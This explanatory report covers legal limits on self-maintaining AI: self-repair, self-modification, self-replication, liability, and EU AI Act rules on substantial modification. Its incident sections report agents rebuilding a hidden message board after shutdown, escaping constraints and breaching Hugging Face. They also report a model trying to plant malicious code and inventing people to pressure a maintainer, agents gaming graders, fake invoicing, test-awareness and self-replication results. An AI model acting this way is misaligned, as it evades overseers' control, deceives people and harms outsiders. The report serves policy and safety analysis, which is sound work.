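# Legal and licensing limits on autonomous, self-maintaining AI systems

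## What is a self-maintaining AI system, and where can law act on it?

A self-maintaining AI system detects its own faults and repairs, updates or replaces its own parts without a person carrying out each step. People usually build one from components made by others, such as an AI model from one company, a coding agent (a program that uses a model to write and run software) from another, some monitoring tools and a rented server. Once connected, these components can run for months with little attention. Law can act on such systems through product approval, liability for damage, software license terms and, in some proposals, outright bans. The main argument for restricting them is that they can keep changing after people have stopped checking them.

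A self-maintaining system repeatedly monitors its own operation, diagnoses faults, makes changes, tests them and continues running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that might one day keep themselves running without an owner, describes nearly the same cycle: observe, propose an update, test, deploy, monitor, roll back. The cycle includes rollback because repairs can go wrong. Another version of *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes that attempts at self-improvement can break behaviour that used to work.

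An ordinary overnight software update falls outside the definition, since an engineer at the vendor found the fault and wrote the fix. A person may still have a large part in a self-maintaining system, by setting its goals, approving some of its changes or being able to shut it down. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2019) distinguishes automated functions such as cruise control, which a driver supervises, from autonomous ones, where the vehicle makes decisions without a driver's input. A repair that nobody supervises is autonomous in this sense.

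### A pump controller and its five repairs

In a hypothetical case, a water utility wants its pumps to run through the night with no engineer on site. An engineering firm builds a controller for it from four components, which are (1) an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), (2) a commercial coding agent, (3) software that reads the pressure and flow sensors, and (4) an account with a cloud provider that rents out servers. The firm is the assembler because it combined these parts into a working system, though it made none of them. The controller can make five repairs to itself.

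| Repair | What changes | Ability involved |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Restart a crashed process | Nothing in the code; the same program runs again | Self-repair |
| (b) Patch a security flaw in its own code | The code | Self-repair through self-modification |
| (c) Retrain its fault detector | The parameters of one specialised model | Self-repair through self-modification |
| (d) Swap its underlying model | The component that does the diagnosing and planning | Self-repair through self-modification |
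| (e) Copy itself to a second server after an outage | The number and location of running copies | Self-repair through self-replication |

A regulator, a court or a software vendor would have quite different questions about each of the five, even though all five keep the water flowing and a utility manager might call them all "maintenance".

### Five abilities that come apart

Self-repair means a system returning itself to a working state. Self-modification means a system changing its own code, instructions, settings or model weights. The two overlap only in part, because some repairs change none of these and a system can also modify itself when nothing has broken.

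Self-replication, making a working copy on another machine, needs no self-modification either. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes servers that rent further servers and copy themselves onto them, under economic parameters that each copy inherits. The paper reports tests on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of the market for rented servers, before any full-scale live deployment. In other experiments, copies take over machines instead of renting them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, reports on a prototype virus that breaks into computers and uses their processors to run the AI models that plan its next infections. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, recounts an October 2026 paper by the AI company Anthropic in which the model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials. The testers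 had left a debugging port open without a password, so they treat the result as an upper bound and add that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Repair (e) is much tamer, because the copy goes to an account that the utility pays for, under credentials that the utility issued.

In recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, and each improvement makes the next one easier. None of the five repairs does this. Retraining improves the utility's fault detector, but the detector does not do the retraining. Repair (d) comes closest, because a stronger model may write better patches and choose its own successor better, although somebody else still trains the new model.

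The fifth ability is paying for one's own computing. The pump controller can spend money, because repair (e) may rent a server on the utility's account, but it earns none. Qu and colleagues write the threshold for a self-funding agent as E(R) ≥ C, where E(R) is expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and C is the cost of operation over the same period. C covers model use, outside tools, rented computing and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failures and retries. An agent that meets this threshold still depends on its host, who can shut the server down whatever the agent's balance. According to Qu and colleagues, the agent escapes that dependence once new copies start faster than anyone can take old ones down.

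Qu and colleagues arrange these properties in four ascending levels: tool use, income, replication, and adaptive self-modification. The order makes sense as a roadmap to an ownerless agent, but it is misleading as a description of systems that people might install. The pump controller can replicate and modify itself, yet it has no income. A legal rule that treated autonomy as one quantity, rising level by level, would misclassify the controller.

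### From autonomic computing to Ouroboros

The idea of self-maintaining computer systems is older than language models. In 2001 IBM published a manifesto in which Paul Horn invited customers and competitors to help build computing systems "that regulate themselves" (*Autonomic Attributes and the Grand Challenge*, 2004). These systems were meant to deal with software complexity. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes software environments of tens of millions of lines of code, which administrators found almost impossible to manage. IBM took the name "autonomic computing" from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates breathing and digestion without conscious attention. Its chief executive, Sam Palmisano, summed up the aim as "self-protecting, self-healing, self-optimizing, and self-configuring" systems (quoted in InformIT's *Introducing Autonomic Computing*).

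In Kephart and Chess's vision, administrators stay in charge by setting high-level objectives, and the systems manage themselves to meet them. Coding agents have since made the third step of the loop possible in full, because they can write a repair that no engineer prepared.

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, August 2026) describes a coding agent of the same name. Its developers built a harness, which is the software around a model that feeds it context, runs its tools and checks its work. The agent can rewrite nearly everything except the model, which comes from an outside company. It can change its prompts, tools and core code, and the next task then runs on the rewritten version.

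Before adopting a change, the software runs automatic checks and takes a digital fingerprint of the proposed change. A panel of several AI models reviews the change, and the software then checks the fingerprint again so that nobody can alter the change between review and adoption. If too few reviewers respond, the change cannot pass. The owner also chooses one of three modes. The first blocks edits to the agent's own code, the second permits ordinary edits but protects the files that hold its governing rules, and the third also permits edits to those files, subject to review.

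The longest public deployment, an agent named Hope, had run for 161 days by 6 August 2026. In that time, Razzhigaev and colleagues counted 1,085 self-modification commits (recorded changes to a code base) and 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-editing. Reviewers blocked 63.5% of attempts in the recent part of the run.

Two repairs show the loop in operation. Members of the public noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, and the agent traced the duplicates to a path in its code and added a guard against them. Nobody complained about the second fault, which kept aborting Hope's deep reviews of its own code. The agent found that the bundle of code for review had become too large for the model to read at once, not that the model was unavailable, as it had appeared. It then replaced the method of assembling the bundle with one that limits its size and favours the files most central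 to the program.

The developers kept two controls outside the agent's reach, a spending limit that its ordinary tools cannot raise and a stop command that a separate supervising program reads before the agent receives anything. Hope had by then used $110,600 worth of model time, and Razzhigaev and colleagues list no income to offset that cost.

This is good evidence of sustained self-repair and self-modification, but weaker evidence of recursive improvement. After an audit, Ouroboros's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 hard command-line tasks, was 86.74%, the best anyone had reported. But the developers ran their benchmarks on frozen versions with self-modification switched off, so the scores do not measure how five months of self-editing affected Hope. They call one mode of operation "recursive free evolution" because finishing one improvement can schedule the next, but they do not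 measure whether each improvement makes the next one easier. They also concede that they followed a single lineage, and that AI reviewers can share the blind spots of the agent whose work they review.

### Automaton: the claims and the record

Automaton, an open-source project that Sigil Wen's Conway Research released in early 2026, is meant to provide an ability that Ouroboros lacks. Its README presents it as the first AI that can "earn its own existence". When first started, the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet, which it uses to buy server time and model use from Conway Cloud, a service that doesn't require a human to open an account. As the balance falls, the program switches to a cheaper model and drops tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. It can edit its own source code, except for a few protected files, and it logs every change. According to the README, a successful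 instance also rents a new server, funds a second wallet and starts a "child" there.

The code exists, and an outside reader who writes as vmxd thought it well made, but one user's agent reportedly earned nothing with it. vmxd's article, *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, does not name the repository but repeats Automaton's pitch almost word for word. It relays the user's report of a 14-day run in which the agent completed 276 goals and spent $39.26 on model use. The goals had titles like "Create live proposal batch #265", and the agent was writing sales material for customers who did not exist. vmxd's explanation is that a wallet lets an agent spend, and the engineering had gone into spending.

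That is one run by one user. Wen's own account is more hopeful, but less so than the slogan. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises a February interview in which Wen said thousands of agents were already running but was vague about which strategies made money. He also said that he was loading server credits himself, $1,000 at a time, and had maxed out personal credit cards to keep up, so his credit was funding at least some of those agents. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, a somewhat sympathetic article from the crypto press, judges that Conway Cloud's ability to deliver at scale was "yet to be verified". COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, a much more hostile analysis, finds no external evaluation or adversarial testing in the project, but still concludes that current versions probably cannot do serious harm.

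Tests of other agents had similar results. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test that gave seven frontier models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had earned nothing and used about $2,800 in model time. One had sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, which the testers voided. At least one agent has made a sale. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) describes buying a commission from an agent on a different platform, iLands. The $8 sale shows that an agent can find a customer, but not that its revenue covers its costs.

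Payment statistics do not settle the point either. Automaton's code uses x402, a protocol through which software can pay for services in digital currency, and enthusiasts cite x402's hundreds of millions of payments as proof of an agent economy. But Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that an interested party can manufacture such payments at almost no cost and that the public record does not show who controls them.

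Even the two versions of *Self-Sovereign Agent* differ on whether agents can fund themselves. In the version of 16 March 2026, Qu and colleagues interpret existing benchmarks as showing that agents can cover their costs on a range of tasks. The other version stresses how often agents fail at long freelance projects and refers to "the current absence of fully self-sovereign agents". Both call for tests under realistic market conditions. Self-funding is therefore unproven, although 72 hours is a short trial and the cost of running models is dropping quickly.

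### Six points where law can act

Rules can attach to a self-maintaining system at six points. The pump controller passes through all of them.

1. Building components. A rule can bind the company that trains the model or sells the coding agent, before anyone has a pump in mind.
2. Combining them. Here the rule binds the engineering firm. It may have altered none of the parts, but it decided that the coding agent could write to the controller's own code.
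3. Deploying the system. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. In this case they are the firm and the utility.
4. Letting it change. A legislature could leave restarts alone, require an engineer's consent for a model swap and forbid copying altogether. It could also demand a fresh assessment once a change is large enough, which EU law calls a substantial modification.
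5. Supplying its resources. Cloud providers, model vendors and payment companies can refuse service or cut it off.
6. Compensating harm. If a bad patch stops the pumps and floods a street, a court or an insurer has to decide who pays.

The fifth point matters most where the others fail. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine blockchain agents whose owners have died and which nobody can switch off. Control then passes to digital currency issuers, who can freeze funds, and to websites, which can drop a listing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* proposes that governments watch for unusual patterns of automated server rental, but argues that such central control would make ownerless agents rarer without eliminating them.

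At each of the six points, the law can reach a person or an organisation. Chesterman treats regulation as public control over a set of activities, and worries that an activity might fall outside any public body's effective jurisdiction because an AI system now performs it. Hu and Fangting describe the link that prevents this. A human principal pays for the agent, sets its objective and answers for the consequences, and logging, oversight and liability all depend on that person. COAI Research regards Automaton's design as a deliberate attempt to remove that link. The link remains intact for the pump controller. The utility, the firm, the coding-agent vendor and the cloud provider each have an address and a bank account, so the difficulty is deciding which of them the law should act on.

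### Approval, liability and two kinds of licence

Some legal tools work before harm and others after it. Prior approval bars anyone from selling or using a product until someone has checked it. One such check is a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body determines whether the product meets the legal requirements. Liability lets a firm sell a product without prior approval but makes the firm pay if the product injures someone.

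A well-known accident illustrates both liability and conditions set in advance. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Chesterman recounts that the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking, a function that had been disabled to reduce erratic driving, and that the safety driver had probably been watching a television show. Whether Uber, the driver or the maker of the software should answer for the death is a question of liability. When the cars returned to the road eight months later, they could go no faster than 25 miles an hour and could not drive at night or in the wet. These conditions were set in advance and apply regardless of who was at fault in Tempe.

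Self-modification complicates both tools. An assessor approves a particular version, and COAI Research objects that the next self-edit may invalidate the result. Liability does not require anyone to foresee which repair will go wrong, and a firm that expects to pay for a bad patch has a reason to test it. But an injured person must trace the harm to someone. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that this gets harder as a system copies and alters itself, and suggests compulsory insurance or a bond so that there is money to claim. If repair (b) must wait for approval, the utility runs its pumps with a known security flaw until then. If it need not wait, the flaw can be fixed tonight, but the utility's customers bear the risk that the patch is bad and the firm cannot pay.

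The word "licence" has different meanings in public and private law, and debates about AI often confuse them. A government licence is a public authority's prior permission for an activity that would otherwise be unlawful, such as driving. The authority can attach conditions to the licence or revoke it. A software licence is a rights-holder's permission to use a component, often with conditions. If the engineering firm breaks those conditions, the rights-holder may sue, end the permission or do nothing.

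Ouroboros and Automaton are both released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell the code and disclaims all warranties. If a country required a government licence to put either program in charge of a utility's pumps, the utility would still need that licence. The government licence would not let the utility use a coding agent whose vendor had refused to supply it.

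## Why restrict systems that repair themselves?

Few people would object to a pump controller that restarts a crashed process. Objections start when the controller rewrites its own code, replaces the model that does its planning, or starts a copy of itself on another server. Three published arguments are relevant to those repairs, but they concern AI agents in general and need some adapting before they apply to a system whose main job is to keep running.

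### Agents that nobody can test safely

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can test safely. They are concerned about long-term planning agents, which Osogami (2025) describes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* as able to plan over long periods far better than people can. Osogami sets out the argument in five steps.

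1. An agent that pursues a goal over a long period often does better if it controls its surroundings, including the people who might interrupt it.
2. A sufficiently capable agent could act on this by deceiving people or getting around their controls.
3. A realistic test of such an agent is dangerous, because a failure could itself cause irreversible harm.
4. A contained test is safer but proves little, because the agent may recognise it as a test and behave well until it is over.
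5. No test can therefore show that the agent is safe, and regulators should not let anyone build it.

Cohen and colleagues would count a system as "dangerously capable" if its developer put enough resources into training to make these abilities possible, without anyone having to show that the system had misbehaved.

Step 5 is the easiest to dispute. Contained tests can reveal a good deal when agents fail them, as some do, even if a pass may prove little. Developers can also test weaker models first and read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. These methods don't prove that an agent is safe, but regulators also approve drugs and aircraft without proof of safety. An outright ban follows only if one wrong approval could be catastrophic, which depends on how capable the agent is. The argument therefore depends mostly on what "sufficiently" means in step 2. According to Osogami,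 the only specific measure of it that Cohen and colleagues suggest is the computing power used in training.

The pump controller's current model is presumably far below that level. Repair (d) could change this, because the controller might install a much stronger model without anyone at the utility deciding that it should.

### Control that people hand over

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reviewed agent products and research in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* and concluded that risks to people grow as a user hands over more control. They add that agents which leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit, though the balance depends on the task and on what the person does. They therefore argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning "systems capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints".

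The controller writes and runs its own code whenever it patches a flaw, so whether it is permitted depends on the last three words of the restriction. It remains permitted if the engineering firm sets limits that the controller cannot alter, as Ouroboros's developers did for their agent.

A person who is formally in control may contribute very little, which is a problem for the first premise. The Uber test car in Tempe had a safety driver, who did not prevent the accident. An engineer who approves forty patches a night without reading them catches no mistakes, and known flaws stay open while the patches wait for approval. Handing over control can therefore lower or raise risk, depending on whether the person would have caught mistakes that the software misses. This objection is weaker for an agent with no fixed limits, because nobody is then in a position to catch its mistakes.

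### Counting steps instead of computing power

Osogami accepts much of Cohen and colleagues' case but wants a different measure of danger. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common estimate of that total is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (word fragments). For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 4 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

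Osogami objects that agents now get much of their reasoning ability from computation they do after training, while working. Measuring that computation instead is difficult because several operators may run the same agent in parallel, one run may reuse results stored by another, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use. Repair (c), in which the controller retrains its own fault detector, is a small example of this last problem.

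Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent takes in a row without a person stepping in. He reasons that developers can spot and exclude single harmful actions, and that a few harmless actions are not much worse in combination. But nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of actions are safe when an agent has optimised them towards a goal. In the rule's simplest form, if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, an agent may take T actions before a person steps in. Applying the rule requires a log of the agent's actions, but no knowledge of the state of the outside world, which nobody can observe in full.

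Deciding what counts as one action is difficult. A coding agent can write a script in a single step, and the script can then carry out ten thousand operations. A patch the controller installs once will act on the pumps every second from then on. A developer also cannot rule out the harmful cases in advance when the action is "run this code", because the harm depends on the code.

Experience also accumulates slowly. If n runs of a given length pass without a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and the limit would then rise by one action. Osogami's broader version would also allow sequences that are sufficiently similar to ones with a good record. This would be quicker, but it requires a definition of "sufficiently similar".

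The three proposals would affect the pump controller quite differently.

| Proposal | What triggers the restriction | Effect on the pump controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Training resources large enough to produce a dangerous long-term planner | Probably none now, but repair (d) could cross the line |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Writing and running code beyond predefined constraints | Repair (b) is acceptable inside fixed limits |
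| Osogami | Too many consecutive actions without a person | All five repairs count towards the limit, even restarts |

### Tests of self-copying

Replication is the ability researchers have tested most directly. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University announced in the title of a 2024 paper that frontier AI systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line", and a second paper in 2025 reported replication with no human intervention. According to *SOCK* (2025), the Fudan researchers count a replication as successful when the system creates a separate, running copy with equivalent functions on a device it can reach.

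As *SOCK* points out, that definition covers both copying a file on one machine and copying it to a neighbouring machine, though the second is much harder and matters more for risk. *SOCK* is a benchmark that grades replication and persistence by level. Its developers tested eight models, which succeeded on 65% of the model-task pairings. No model got beyond level 2 on either scale, and overall scores varied widely, from 7.58 to 52.76.

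RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute, tests the component skills an agent would need to replicate itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises the results, reporting that models could already set up cloud servers, write code that spreads itself, and copy out their own weights where security was simple. The newest result comes from Anthropic's October 2026 test on emulated devices, which Saxton recounts.

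These tests measure whether a model can copy itself under favourable conditions, and don't show that it would do so unprompted or survive people's attempts to remove it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once replication is reliable. That seems too strong as a general claim, since by Qu and colleagues' reasoning it holds only if copies appear faster than hosts remove them. Copying would be fairly easy for the pump controller, though, because it runs an open-weight model and already has the files.

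### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI, which was testing the agents, describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent must break software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had left its production safeguards off, but its controls were supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage.

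The trouble had begun weeks earlier, in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in an internal software service. The service became an unofficial message board, and some agents used it to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert led staff to related activity on 27 June, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. By 4 July the agents had overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board.

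Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board by a different method and were back on the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login credentials other people had left exposed and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on dozens of its servers and download four private code repositories. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress named the breach in a shutdown bill on 23 July.

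Impossible tasks were a major reason for the agents' behavior. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read online that the grader also checked the method. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check the method, so the extra work gained them nothing.

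The second message board is the closest example here of a system restoring itself after a shutdown, but only a partial one. No agent diagnosed a fault in its own code and fixed it. OpenAI erased the first board as a side effect of a security fix, before the people leading the response understood what the board was. The research model had trained during the weeks when the first board existed, so its agents may have learned the habit then. Still, the episode shows that removing something agents have built does not necessarily stop them from building it again.

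It also exposes a gap in the definition that Mitchell and colleagues use. OpenAI's agents were semi-autonomous by design because they had predefined constraints, but they got past those constraints and so were closer to fully autonomous in practice. A regulator who adopted that definition would have to check whether a system can get past its constraints, and could not rely on the developer's description alone.

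OpenAI also reports evidence that favours ordinary safeguards over a ban. In later tests, running the agents with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company's current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it had already studied. Some agents read the message board and declined to take part.

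### The UK institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found something similar in its own testing that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

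AISI found no resulting harm and stresses that no model escaped from its test environment. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look unsolvable by permitted means. Still, the testers exposed outsiders to an attack because they wanted realism, which is a small-scale example of step 3 in the argument from Cohen and colleagues.

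In October the institute published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the situation in simulation. An agent on a long task cannot process its whole history at once, so the software around it periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such edits, the model attacked in every run they observed, although when asked directly it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" cut the attacks to 3 runs in 25.

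A controller that runs for months would presumably rely on summaries like these to keep track of its limits. An explicit prohibition helped a great deal in this experiment but did not always work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would normally appear in the operator's instructions, where a model might be more likely to follow them.

Eight models then went through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. The figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were 8% and 7%, and the other four models were at 1% or below.

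The low scores are hard to interpret. Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test, a check on whether it would stay within its limits, in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models attacked far less but suspected such a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. This is good evidence for step 4 from models already on sale. GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to real targets, because in 89% of runs it described the results it was seeing as fabricated.

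### Limited ability as a safeguard

Such incidents are rare, but the rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems without permission. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts, all from cybersecurity tests in which the model might have reached the internet, found three cases, or one in 47,000. In AISI's test, the rate of unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 was nine in 43. A hard task, an open connection and missing filters seem to matter more than any general tendency to act without permission.

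In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. The best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

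This is compatible with the July incidents, because a model can attack a software project without being able to cause a catastrophe. But limited ability becomes a weaker safeguard as models improve. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack in AISI's simulations, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. A more capable model would get past more of those obstacles.

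METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research, the closest of these risks to recursive self-improvement. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

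### What self-maintenance adds

Very little of this evidence is about repair. The replication tests measure copying, and the July incidents involved agents that overstepped their limits to finish a task. None of these studies compared the same agent with self-maintenance switched on and off. Hope, the Ouroboros agent, edited itself only with other models reviewing its changes, so its record is weak evidence about unreviewed editing. The case against self-maintenance in particular therefore rests partly on inference.

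OpenAI and AISI both found that agents took more extreme measures when a task looked impossible. A controller ordered to keep pumps running would face such a task if the fault were a severed sensor cable, which it cannot repair. This suggests that self-maintaining systems need a permitted way to give up and call an engineer. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task looks impossible.

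Systems that repair themselves may also be hard to remove. In AISI's test, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used, much as OpenAI's agents used the message board. To remove a system designed to restore itself, an operator has to find every copy, account and stored instruction that it could restart from.

Self-modification also makes testing less reliable. COAI Research objects that a system's next self-edit may invalidate an assessment. This objection doesn't require deception, whereas the argument from Cohen and colleagues depends on an agent clever enough to recognise a test. A change of model matters most. In simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, although both come from Anthropic. A single repair of type (d) could replace one with the other, whereas restarting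 a crashed process changes nothing that was tested.

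## When does a self-made change require fresh approval in the European Union?

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a fresh conformity assessment after any change that its provider had not planned for and that affects its compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. This applies no matter who makes the change, so a patch that the pump controller writes for itself counts just as an engineer's would. The assessment rarely requires a regulator's consent, because providers of most high-risk systems, including those used in water supply, carry it out themselves. The duty has no practical effect before December 2027, when the first of the Act's high-risk rules start to apply.

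### Is the pump controller high-risk?

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Annex I lists the relevant laws, which cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. The infrastructure entry includes safety components in the supply of water, so whether the controller is high-risk depends mainly on what "safety component" means.

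Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it performs a safety function, or if its failure would endanger property or people's health and safety. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) clarified in July 2026 that a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the failure test with AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The AI is meant to save energy, but it counts as a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

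The European Commission's water-supply examples are similar to the pump controller but do not settle whether it is a safety component. The Commission counts an AI pressure sensor in a water-pressure monitoring system as a safety component, but not a predictive-maintenance tool that is one of several precautions and that the infrastructure can safely run without. The controller is closer to the sensor because it reads pressure sensors and acts on them at night with no engineer on site.

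The engineering firm could reply that the controller merely automates the pumps. It could also cite the Commission's example of a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges. That system is a safety component partly because operators can manage the bridge without it, whereas the pumps cannot run at night without the controller. But the Omnibus's clause on failure weighs against the firm. If a bad patch could burst a main or cut off a hospital's water, the controller is probably high-risk, and the rest of this analysis assumes that it is.

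The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification under the AI Act on 19 May 2026, and consultation closed on 23 July. Lawyers disagree about how far the draft reaches, partly because they are looking at different routes to high-risk status. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) finds that the draft captures more AI in regulated products than businesses may have assumed, while McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure route a "narrow gateway". A newsletter, EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), reports that the final version is due by the end of the year. The guidelines will not bind the courts even when final.

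### General-purpose systems

The coding agent inside the controller may itself be high-risk, because its vendor sells it for almost any programming task. Under the draft guidelines, if a vendor's materials present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose and the system as high-risk, especially where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes the excluded uses.

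DLA Piper (2026), by contrast, argues that the user of a general-purpose tool defines its intended purpose and so may take on a provider's duties under Article 25, which governs responsibility along the supply chain. The Act's wording fits the Commission's approach better, since Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider". The choice between the two approaches has large consequences for updates. If the coding agent is high-risk in its own right, its vendor must consider the rules on modification every time it releases a new version, even though most customers never use the agent with a pump.

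### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification, and a provider can apply the definition as three questions.

1. Did the change happen after the system went on the market or into service? Changes during development don't count.
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, the change is not substantial.
3. Does the change affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system? Either is enough. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

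If an unplanned change meets the third test, Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment. This applies even if the system stays with the same deployer, as the controller does with the utility. For water supply and most other Annex III uses, the procedure is "internal control", in which the provider checks its own system without an outside body. The Commission can later require outside assessment for these uses.

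The provider may not have to repeat the whole assessment. The EU's "Blue Guide" to product rules, on which the Act's concept draws, does not require makers to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. But a narrow reassessment is possible only if the provider knows what the change affected, which is harder to establish for code it did not write.

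*Recital 128* treats a system as new, and therefore not yet assessed, if it has changed in a way that "may affect" compliance. Its examples are a change of operating system or software architecture. This test is broader than the one in Article 3(23), which requires that compliance "is affected". Only the article is binding, but the recital helps to interpret it, so a cautious firm would treat a repair as a substantial modification if its effect on compliance were uncertain.

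Article 43(4) also contains an exception for systems that "continue to learn" in use. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation under point 2(f) of Annex IV. This works as a pre-approved change plan, and regulators of medical products have developed the approach further. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Retraining a fault detector clearly fits that description. A coding agent that rewrites the controller's software also adapts how functions are carried out, though few engineers would call that learning.

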